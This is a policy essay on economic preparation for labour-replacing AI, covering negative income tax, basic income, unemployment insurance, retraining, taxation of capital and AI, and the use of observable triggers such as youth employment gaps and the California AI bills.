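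The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups possible futures by whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. These scenarios are useful for decisions that bring results within a few years, such as which training courses to fund. They are less useful for planning the payment system, which would not open until 2032 even if work began in 2026. A slowdown before 2030 also leaves open whether labour-replacing AI arrives later, for example in 2045, or never.

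### Two assessments from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published two works titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay and a research paper. In the essay, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for their effect on people's agency and democratic power, for welfare and resilience, for feasibility, and for durability across scenarios. The essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by Google researchers, which says its pieces should not be read as the company's official view.

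A policy can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. A generous payment to everyone would protect welfare but might be impossible to finance. A law banning machines from offices might be simple to write but leave everyone poorer. The ministry's question about which policies make sense whether such AI comes soon, late or never is about durability, but a durable policy need not be the best one in any single scenario.

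*Economic Policy for AGI* uses an automated evaluation by several AI agents to test the 24 measures mentioned at the start. The scenarios range from mild disruption, where people need help between jobs, to a theoretical limit with no paid work. The paper calls its phased plan a "least regret" strategy, and adds industrial policy for particular sectors to the negative income tax.

Automated assessment is cheap, and anyone can repeat it with different assumptions. Its main weakness is that agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If nine independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If all nine always make the same mistakes, asking nine is no better than asking one. Language models also learn from what people have written, and economists have written a great deal in favour of negative income taxes,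 so a high score for that policy could partly reflect those writings. Human experts have no data from an economy without paid work either, but a ministry can at least question them about their reasons.

Any assessment across scenarios, by people or by machines, also has to combine the results. The scores below are invented.

| | Mild disruption | Severe disruption | No paid work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
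| Retraining | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Basic income | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Negative income tax | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.7 |

The negative income tax has the highest average because it does not score badly in any of the three cases. But a plain average treats the cases as equally likely. A planner who gave them chances of 80, 15 and 5 per cent would rank retraining first, with a score of 7.05, against 6.2 for the negative income tax and 3.75 for basic income. Ranking policies by their plain average therefore involves an assumption about how likely labour-replacing AI is, even if nobody states it.

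*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that AI companies' plans for redistribution cannot work, because the people affected usually have to force the powerful to accept a social contract, and because nobody yet knows what an economy with AGI would look like. This is a good reason for Google not to decide how much a laid-off translator should receive, but a weaker objection to a government setting up a way to pay her, since the public could settle the amount later.

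### How a negative income tax works

Under a negative income tax, people who earn little receive money from the tax office and people who earn more pay it. The payment depends on a guaranteed amount G, which goes to someone with no earnings, and a rate t at which the payment shrinks as earnings rise:

payment = G − t × earnings

With a guarantee of £10,000 and a rate of 50 per cent, the payment reaches zero at earnings of £20,000. Above that, the payment is negative, so the person pays tax.

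| Earnings | Payment | Income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| £10,000 | £5,000 | £15,000 |
| £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| £40,000 | −£10,000 | £30,000 |

A basic income of £10,000 for everyone, with a 50 per cent tax on all earnings, would leave each of these people with the same income, but more money would change hands. Under the basic income, the person earning £40,000 receives £10,000 and pays £20,000 in tax. The negative income tax collects only the £10,000 difference, so it looks much cheaper in the budget, but the tax office has to know what people earn before it can pay them. If it found out only once a year, someone who lost her job in May might wait until the following spring for a payment.

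A negative income tax suits a ministry that doesn't know whether or when such AI will come, because payments rise automatically when wages fall. Suppose the state pays £10,000 to each adult who earns nothing and £5,000 to each who earns £10,000, and collects £10,000 from each who earns £40,000. If 20 of 100 adults earn nothing, 20 earn £10,000 and 60 earn £40,000, the state pays out £300,000 and collects £600,000, which leaves £300,000 for everything else it does. If machines then take most of the work, so that 80 adults earn nothing, 15 earn £10,000 and five earn £40,000, the state pays out £875,000 without needing a new law or a forecast. But it collects only £50,000, so the other £825,000 has to come from another source.

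It would also reach people whose pay fell while they kept their jobs, which would be valuable if Imas is right that wages will fall before employment does.

If labour-replacing AI never comes, the scheme's main drawback is its effect on low-paid work. Someone who earns an extra £100 keeps £50, and in American experiments in the late 1960s and the 1970s, people on such schemes worked somewhat less. Lowering the rate to 25 per cent would let that person keep £75. But the payment would then reach zero only at an income of £40,000, so nobody in the original group of 100 would pay tax, and the state would have to find £350,000 for the scheme elsewhere.

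### Sorting the measures

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful across scenarios from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. The first group includes the technical staff, monitoring and testing already mentioned, as well as forums where countries can coordinate. These should keep their value even if researchers abandon current methods, because they are not tied to any one kind of AI. The second group includes strict safety requirements in the near future, which make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce, which makes sense only if it is not.

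Many economic measures belong partly on each side, because a government can build a system without using it at full scale.

| Measure | Loss if such AI never comes | How much the date matters |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring AI's effect on jobs and pay | Very small | Hardly at all |
| A system that can pay every household | Part of the building cost | Little, if work starts early |
| Stronger unemployment insurance | Small | Little, until most people have lost their wages |
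| Retraining | None, if the course suits the jobs available | A great deal |
| Moving tax from labour to capital or consumption | Moderate, depending on the rates | A good deal |
| Public shares in AI profits | From nothing to most of the stake | A good deal |
| A full basic income | Large, every year | A great deal |

#### Measurement and payment systems

Better labour-market monitoring is the easiest policy to defend, because a government would also want to know quickly who was losing work in an ordinary recession. RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends monitoring in real time, based on 26 tabletop games held between April 2025 and May 2026. In each game, a group of usually 10 to 16 former officials, business leaders and researchers spent two hours working through a crisis caused by advanced AI. In nearly every game, players warned that job losses could outpace the programmes meant to deal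 with them. The games assumed the crisis, so the players' agreement is not evidence of how likely it is. The statistics should cover pay, hours and hiring as well as unemployment, in case employers cut wages before they cut staff.

On the earlier invented figures, the ministry would lose £6 billion on the payment system if labour-replacing AI never came. RAND also recommends that legislatures approve emergency fiscal powers in advance. If the powers are never used, little is lost beyond the time spent passing the law. The central bank could not provide this support instead, as Korinek explained in slides for the Bank of England. He calls monetary policy a blunt instrument for a fall in demand caused by labour-market disruption, and prefers fiscal policy. Lower interest rates encourage spending across the economy, whereas payments can go directly to people who have lost their wages.

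#### Unemployment insurance

Automation may come in bursts even if machines never replace most workers. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions. Insurance that expands quickly in a downturn would therefore be useful in every scenario. If labour-replacing AI never came, the ministry would have paid for somewhat longer and more generous benefits, and some people would have taken longer to look for work.

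Suppose that everyone used to earn the same wage, that the unemployed receive a share b of it, and that contributions from people still in work pay for this. If u is the share of the workforce without a job, the contribution rate has to be:

b × u / (1 − u)

If benefits are half the old wage, workers must contribute 2.6 per cent of their pay when unemployment is 5 per cent, 5.6 per cent when it is 10 per cent, and half their pay when it is 50 per cent. Once two-thirds of the workforce is unemployed, contributions would take everything earned by those still working. Contributions could therefore fund the insurance through the job losses that Dynan and colleagues consider, and through somewhat larger ones. If losses went beyond that, the same offices and records could be used to deliver a payment funded in another way.

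According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic proposes changing unemployment insurance in stages as unemployment rises. In a severe recession, insurance would become automatic, uniform and longer-lasting. If unemployment then passed its historical peaks, payments would gradually depend less on people's previous wages and become more like a basic income.

Wage insurance covers part of the gap in pay when someone takes a worse-paid job. If a designer who earned £40,000 found work at £28,000, a scheme that covered half the gap would pay her £6,000 a year for a limited time. Wage insurance would help with ordinary job losses even if labour-replacing AI never came, but it would not help someone who could not find another job.

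#### Retraining

Retraining pays best if labour-replacing AI never comes, whereas the usual worry is that preparation would then be wasted. Suppose a one-year course costs £15,000, including lost earnings, and raises a worker's pay by £4,000 a year afterwards. Ignoring interest, it takes almost four years of work to recover the cost.

| When machines take over the new job | Net gain from the course |
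|---|---|
| 3 years from now | −£7,000 |
| 5 years from now | £1,000 |
| 20 years from now | £61,000 |
| Never, with 30 years of work after the course | £105,000 |

The dates in this table are for one occupation, so a ministry can improve the odds by choosing courses carefully. If Korinek is right that robots will lag behind, training as an electrician should keep its value longer than training as a bookkeeper. Dynan and colleagues point out that if demand for a skill declines gradually, some workers retire and newcomers choose other fields, so fewer people lose their jobs. A rapid decline creates a much greater need for retraining and leaves less time for it to pay off. If the forecast is wrong, less is lost on a short course than on a long degree.

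#### Moving tax away from labour

If wages shrink as a share of national income, the need to tax other things depends partly on growth. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income and the state taxes them at 30 per cent, while it taxes income from capital at 15 per cent. It collects 24 per cent of national income. If the wage share halves to 30 per cent, it collects 19.5 per cent. But if national income has also doubled, it collects 39 units of revenue for every 24 it collected before. At unchanged tax rates, revenue falls only if the economy grows by less than about 23 per cent over the same period. A finance ministry should worry most about machines that displace workers without adding much output, or whose profits go to a company in another country. Even if revenue rises, it might not be enough, because far more people would need the state's help.

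Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect the right tax to change over time. At first, as wages decline but people still do most of the consuming, governments can raise most of their revenue from consumption taxes. Later, autonomous AGI systems might produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources, so a tax on what people consume would miss much of the economy. Governments would then have to tax the systems, which Korinek and Lockwood treat as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake.

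Suppose a stock of machines worth £100 billion would grow by 20 per cent a year if untaxed. A yearly tax of 15 per cent of its value raises £15 billion at first and about £40 billion a year after 20 years, because the stock still grows by 5 per cent a year. A tax of 5 per cent raises £5 billion at first but £82 billion a year after 20 years. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. It also depends on whether people have anything to live on until the larger revenue arrives.

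If labour-replacing AI never comes, a large shift from taxing wages to taxing capital and consumption could do real damage. Higher taxes on capital may discourage investment that would have raised wages. Higher taxes on consumption fall on pensioners who already paid income tax on the money they are spending. Lower taxes on wages would partly offset this damage by making people cheaper to employ.

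*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a narrower measure, a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. If AI remained an ordinary tool, this would be like taxing spreadsheets. A small firm would pay more for software that helped its bookkeeper, and some firms would do without it. The ministry could limit this loss by starting at a very low rate, and it would learn how to measure and collect the tax before it needed the money.

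#### Public shares in AI profits

A government can claim part of the profits from AI through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on the public's behalf, or a windfall clause, in which a company promises to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The clause costs almost nothing if labour-replacing AI never comes, because profits never reach the threshold. Its weakness is enforcement, because a company with profits that high would be one of the richest in the world.

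A fund that bought only AI companies could lose most of its money if AI disappointed investors. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would lose much less, but it would also gain less if a few AI companies captured most of the profits. Such concentration is more likely if Imas is right that AI agents that work well together could remove the present limits on firm size.

The date AI arrives matters because a public investment fund needs time to grow, and shares become expensive once investors expect AI's profits. Suppose a country with 55 million adults invests £50 billion and earns 5 per cent a year after inflation. After 20 years the fund would hold about £133 billion, and its annual return would pay each adult around £120. Even if AI then made the fund ten times as valuable, each would receive only about £1,200 a year. To replace wages, the public stake would have to be many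 times larger, and buying it now would be a huge bet on such AI arriving.

A smaller public stake can still be worthwhile if labour-replacing AI never arrives. Trammell and Ho note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that owners of capital might take a much larger share of income even if many well-paid jobs remained. People who own no shares would then fall behind while keeping their jobs, and a public fund would give them part of the gain.

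#### Universal basic income

For the same 55 million adults, a basic income of £10,000 a year costs £550 billion. This money goes from taxpayers to recipients, and many people are both, so the transfer itself is not a loss to the economy if labour-replacing AI never comes. The loss comes from the higher taxes, which discourage some work and investment, and from giving up the better-targeted help that the same revenue could have paid for. If each extra pound of tax reduced output by 25 pence, the full scheme would reduce output by nearly £140 billion a year.

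Korinek's article for the IMF, like his paper with Juelfs, suggests starting with a small basic income. A payment of £10 a week would cost about £29 billion a year and, on the same assumption, reduce output by about £7 billion. Over 20 years without labour-replacing AI, the lost output would total more than £140 billion, about 14 times the £10 billion cost of building the payment system in the earlier example. The ministry would need a good reason to send the money every week. One is that a system in constant use is less likely to fail in an emergency. But the ministry could get much of that benefit for less by using the system for existing payments, such as pensions and child benefit, and testing it once a year with a small payment to everyone else.

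## Can governments wait for observable signs before they act?

A minister who trusts neither the forecasts nor the arguments about possibility can still plan. She can prepare a policy now and hold it back until an agreed observable event, called a trigger, occurs. For example, the finance ministry might build its payment system and have a law passed under which payments begin when unemployment reaches 10 per cent. The ministry would not need a view on when, or whether, labour-replacing AI will arrive.

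Some triggers start a policy automatically, while others only require someone to review it. Both kinds work only if the sign appears early enough to leave time for a response and people agree that it has appeared.

### Which sign for which policy

Because capability, deployment and social transformation can come years apart, Sarma and colleagues recommend a different sign for each kind of policy.

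Security policy should respond to what AI models have been shown to do. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it, so governments need staff who can test models before their release. For these policies, Sarma and colleagues would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since building a testing centre too early does far less harm than missing a dangerous model. Innovation policy should not wait for any sign. Research programmes take years to mature, and a government that cut and restored their funding with every new forecast would waste much of the money.

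Labour policy can follow observed economic effects, such as job losses, lower wages or a jump in productivity. The ministry's payments can wait for such effects, but Sarma and colleagues stress that governments have to build the means of responding years earlier. They also warn that responding step by step assumes the disruption will unfold over years. If AI took over most office work within months, there might be no comparable jobs to retrain people for.

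They give two examples of signs that should make planners reconsider a long timeline: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first could come soon. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and two weeks of work is about 80 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 to 80 hours in a little over nine months, though only at a 50 per cent success rate. But METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so models might pass the threshold before anyone could show that they had. Detecting the second sign would require records that AI companies hold, and Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to share them for fear of competitors and regulators.

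Sarma and colleagues doubt that observable signs should serve as automatic "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute what they mean once a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances. Thresholds based on the indicators that Sarma and colleagues propose can also quickly go out of date. Early in 2026 they described leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the test's hardest tier, so a payment scheme tied to that test would have started paying people who were still employed.

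They would therefore use the indicators to structure regular reviews. This is sensible for security, where the response depends on exactly what a model can do, but less convincing for benefits. A household without an income needs money whatever caused the loss, and a legislature can decide in advance how to provide it.

### Dean Ball and the two California bills

Dean Ball's change of mind about AI regulation is a rare case of someone naming a trigger in public and then acting on it. The bill he opposed in 2024, SB 1047, dealt with catastrophic risks, not jobs. A California State Assembly analysis describes its target as models so advanced that they "are not yet known to exist". The final version would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and required their developers to publish safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and hire outside auditors.

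Ball debated the bill in August 2024 on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*. He wanted much more evidence that AI was about to improve dramatically before accepting a new kind of regulation, and he expected Congress to act if models began to do frightening things. "Facts will change this conversation," he said. (He later told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".)

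Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, compared the situation to the discovery of a new virus that might or might not cause a pandemic. He said it would be an overreaction to close down society but not to start work on a vaccine, because anyone who waits until exponential growth is obvious has waited too long. He also feared that a late response would come from a few national security officials, without the public debate that had improved the bill. Steve Newman, the third guest, doubted that governments prepare well even after a disaster, and pointed out that the United States had not prioritised nasal vaccines or better monitoring after Covid. Ball replied that the country had responded to Covid itself with astonishing speed, but he accepted that a rushed and badly designed reaction was the main risk of waiting.

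The sign Ball had publicly named was "system 2 reasoning", which *How I Approach AI Policy* describes as a model's ability to check and correct its own work. OpenAI released the first version of o1, the model he judged to have this ability, in September 2024, before the governor had decided whether to sign the bill.

SB 1047's threshold would probably have missed o1. Ball explained why in *An Extraordinary Alien*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, a week after the model's release. The bill and President Biden's executive order both set thresholds at 10²⁶ operations of computing during training, and the EU's AI Act set one at 10²⁵. Lawmakers had assumed that a model's ability depended on how much computing went into training it. OpenAI had instead taught o1 to reason through a problem and given it more time to answer. Ball said he would be surprised if the released versions crossed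 any of the three thresholds, though this was an educated guess because OpenAI had not said how large the models were. The EU can also classify a model as risky on other grounds.

The same kind of threshold can also cover too many developers. Calvin recalled critics of an early draft pointing out that a fixed computing threshold would bring more and more developers under the law as computing got cheaper. The minimum cost of $100 million dealt with that problem but did not address small, capable models.

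Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (AI Safety Newsletter, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*). He then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 put the group's recommendations into law, and Newsom announced on 29 September that he had signed it (Governor of California, 2025). This was a year after the release of o1, even though California already had a draft bill and a legislature willing to act.

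Ball stated his trigger in advance and kept his word. Because the trigger was an ability rather than an amount of computing, he could recognise it in a model of unknown size. But he alone judged whether o1 qualified, and his promise bound nobody else.

We also can't be sure that o1 changed Ball's view of the legislation. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and says it relies mainly on transparency, so he might have supported it in 2024 too. He had also objected to SB 1047 because he thought California should not set rules for the whole country. No AI model could have resolved that objection, and SB 53 is also a California law.

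A trigger written into law binds people who never agreed with it, including later governments unless they repeal it. To bind them, it needs wording that a court can apply, which tempts drafters to use a number, such as an amount of computing power. SB 53 still identifies developers partly by how much computing they use. A legislature could instead describe the worrying ability in words, appoint a body to decide whether any model has it, and promise a vote within 90 days of a finding that one does. The body could exercise the kind of judgement Ball did, although companies would have strong reasons to lobby it.

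### Are young workers the first sign?

If governments are to wait for economic effects before changing labour policy, they must be able to recognise those effects. The most discussed sign is a fall in employment among young people in jobs that AI can partly do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. (Brynjolfsson also helped to organise the economists' statement in July.) The paper found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

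The 19 per cent is a difference between two groups, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19 per cent gap would put the exposed occupations at about 89. Nearly half of the gap would come from growth in the less exposed occupations.

The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks in place of a worker, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to help the worker. Employers have changed how many people they employ rather than basic pay, whereas Alex Imas expects pay to adjust first. A trigger based only on wages would have missed this change.

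In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute most of the fall in junior hiring to remote work. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change over the same period. If the junior share of new hires fell from 30 to 22 per cent in exposed occupations, and from 30 to 27 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect of exposure would be five percentage points.

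When Lambert and Schindler looked at AI alone, they found that moving from an occupation with low exposure to one with high exposure (two standard deviations apart) was associated with a fall of about five points in the junior share of hires by 2025, and of about three points in the share of advertisements open to people with little experience. But they found falls of the same size when they replaced exposure to AI with how easily people can do the job from home. The two measures overlap heavily, since an accountant can use AI and work at home while a roofer can do little of either. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero.

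The timing supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* points out that recent American graduates used to have a lower unemployment rate than workers in general, but their rate rose above the general one in late 2018. It attributes this to universities producing more graduates since 2010.

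The disagreement remains open, however, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also allowed for remote work and still found the gap, as they did when they left out technology firms and computing jobs. But their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, also reports that the patterns weaken after allowing for education, that some of the differences began before generative AI, and that the effect is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The findings are descriptive, and the paper presents them as early indicators.

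This may be partly because the studies measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count employed young people, while Lambert and Schindler count new hires and job advertisements. Suppose everyone starts work at 22 and leaves the age group at 26, and employers permanently cut hiring by 20 per cent. Employment in the group would fall by 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and the full 20 per cent only after four. So a gap that is still widening in 2026 could reflect hiring decisions from 2022 or 2023, whatever caused them. Both causes may also contribute. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work prepared the way for AI by splitting junior office jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read.

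If a legislature had set a trigger in 2025 at a gap of 15 per cent, it would have been met by June 2026. The cause of the gap would hardly matter if the trigger started help for any young person who could not find a first job. But if it started a tax on AI companies, their lawyers would cite Lambert and Schindler, and on present evidence a court could not easily say the lawyers were wrong.

### Benefits that start by themselves

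Governments already use automatic triggers for ordinary unemployment. Since 1970, the American Extended Benefits programme has added weeks of unemployment insurance in states where unemployment passes set levels. Yet Congress passed separate emergency extensions in each of the last four recessions, so legislators evidently thought the automatic weeks were not enough.

For AI, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* proposes "self-activating triggers", under which AI companies would share profits and compensate people who lost their jobs, but only if measured unemployment rose by a certain amount. A company that believes AI will create jobs should expect such an agreement to cost it little. Legislators have shown little interest in preparing for mass job losses. The essay reviews three years of AI bills in state legislatures and, as of May 2026, finds none there or in Congress that dealt with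 mass displacement. Democrats' bills on work mostly limited the use of AI to monitor, hire or dismiss people, while Republicans' bills mostly dealt with data gathering and workforce planning.

The essay also suggests watching for a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment, which it predicts would cause a serious political backlash if the public blamed AI. It acknowledges that the figure is arbitrary. The figure is based on estimates that the party in power loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so it is more useful for predicting elections than for judging how many households are in trouble.

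Whether a threshold is a rise in unemployment or a fixed level matters as much as its size. For example, one trigger could fire when unemployment is two percentage points above its lowest level of the past year, and another when it reaches 8 per cent. Both use a three-month average to smooth out chance movements. In each of three invented paths, unemployment starts at a steady 4.5 per cent.

| Path of unemployment | Two-point rise | Level of 8 per cent |
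|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recession: up 0.4 points a month for eight months, then falling | Fires in month 6 | Never fires |
| Fast job losses from AI: up 0.3 points a month | Fires in month 8 | Fires in month 13 |
| Slow job losses from AI: up 0.1 points a month | Never fires | Fires in month 36 |

The two-point trigger gives a false alarm in the recession. It misses the slow losses because unemployment never rises by more than 1.2 points in a year, and unemployment could climb to 20 per cent without setting it off. The other trigger detects both kinds of AI losses, but late in each case.

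Statistics offices then need time to collect and publish the figures, and the ministry needs time to send the money. If these steps take a month each, payments under the two-point trigger start in month 10 of the fast path, when unemployment is 7.5 per cent. A ministry that waited until the trigger was met to begin its six-year building project would make its first payment almost seven years after the losses began. If unemployment kept rising at the same pace, it would by then be close to 30 per cent.

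Unemployment may also be the wrong thing to measure, since the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, who expected unemployment of only 6 per cent in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Their forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force, however, ranged from roughly 45 to 65 per cent. Suppose that share fell from 62 to 50 per cent while unemployment rose from 4.5 to 6 per cent. The number of people with jobs would fall from about 59 to 47 in every 100 adults, a loss of one job in five, but a policy triggered by a two-point rise in unemployment would not take effect. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better measure, because it includes people who have stopped looking for work among those without jobs and largely excludes students and pensioners.

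National figures can also hide local losses. Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* says that perhaps two million Americans lost their jobs to competition from China between 1999 and 2011, no more than employers lay off in a typical month. Spread over 12 years, that is about 14,000 jobs a month in a labour force of roughly 150 million, far too few to set off any national trigger, yet the losses helped change American politics. Separate triggers for each region or occupation would detect such losses sooner but would also give more false alarms, because figures for small groups fluctuate more.

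### The price of a false alarm

Ordinary recessions will cause most of the alarms. Suppose that over 20 years recessions set off the two-point trigger three times, and AI has a 30 per cent chance of setting it off once. The ministry should then expect 3.3 alarms, of which 0.3, or one in eleven, would be due to AI.

That is acceptable if the trigger only lengthens unemployment insurance, which people need in a recession anyway, but it would be a poor reason to start a permanent basic income. The ministry could therefore lengthen insurance after the two-point rise and require stronger evidence before paying every household, much as Anthropic proposes changing the insurance in stages.

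Output can help distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession, because it normally falls in a recession but would probably grow if machines were taking over the work. The second stage might therefore require employment to be well down while the economy is larger than a year before. Governments would then not have to prove that AI caused any particular job loss. But unemployment often stays high for a while after a recession ends, which could trigger payments when AI was not the cause. And if people who had lost their wages stopped spending, the economy might shrink even though machines could produce more, so the payments would not start when people most needed them.

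Companies' data on how customers use AI could help to show whether AI is causing unemployment, and *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* recommends that companies publish more of it. But if companies had to pay compensation once AI caused enough unemployment, they would be supplying the evidence on whether they owed the money, so government statisticians would need the right to check their records.

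Taxes are harder to trigger than benefits. The obvious measure is labour's share of national income, but statisticians revise it as better data come in, and it depends on how they treat the earnings of the self-employed. Suppose a new tax on profits starts when the share falls below 55 per cent. The first estimate is 54.8 per cent, so companies begin to pay. A year later statisticians revise it to 55.3 per cent, and the companies ask for their money back. Investors would also see the share approaching the threshold, and might move profits abroad before the tax began.

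A sliding rate reduces the first problem. If the tax rose by half a percentage point for every point labour's share fell below 60 per cent, the first estimate would give a rate of 2.6 per cent and the revised one 2.35 per cent. Korinek and Juelfs's indexed basic income works the same way. But a sliding rate responds to anything that lowers labour's share, including a jump in oil profits, so companies would sometimes pay more for reasons unrelated to AI.
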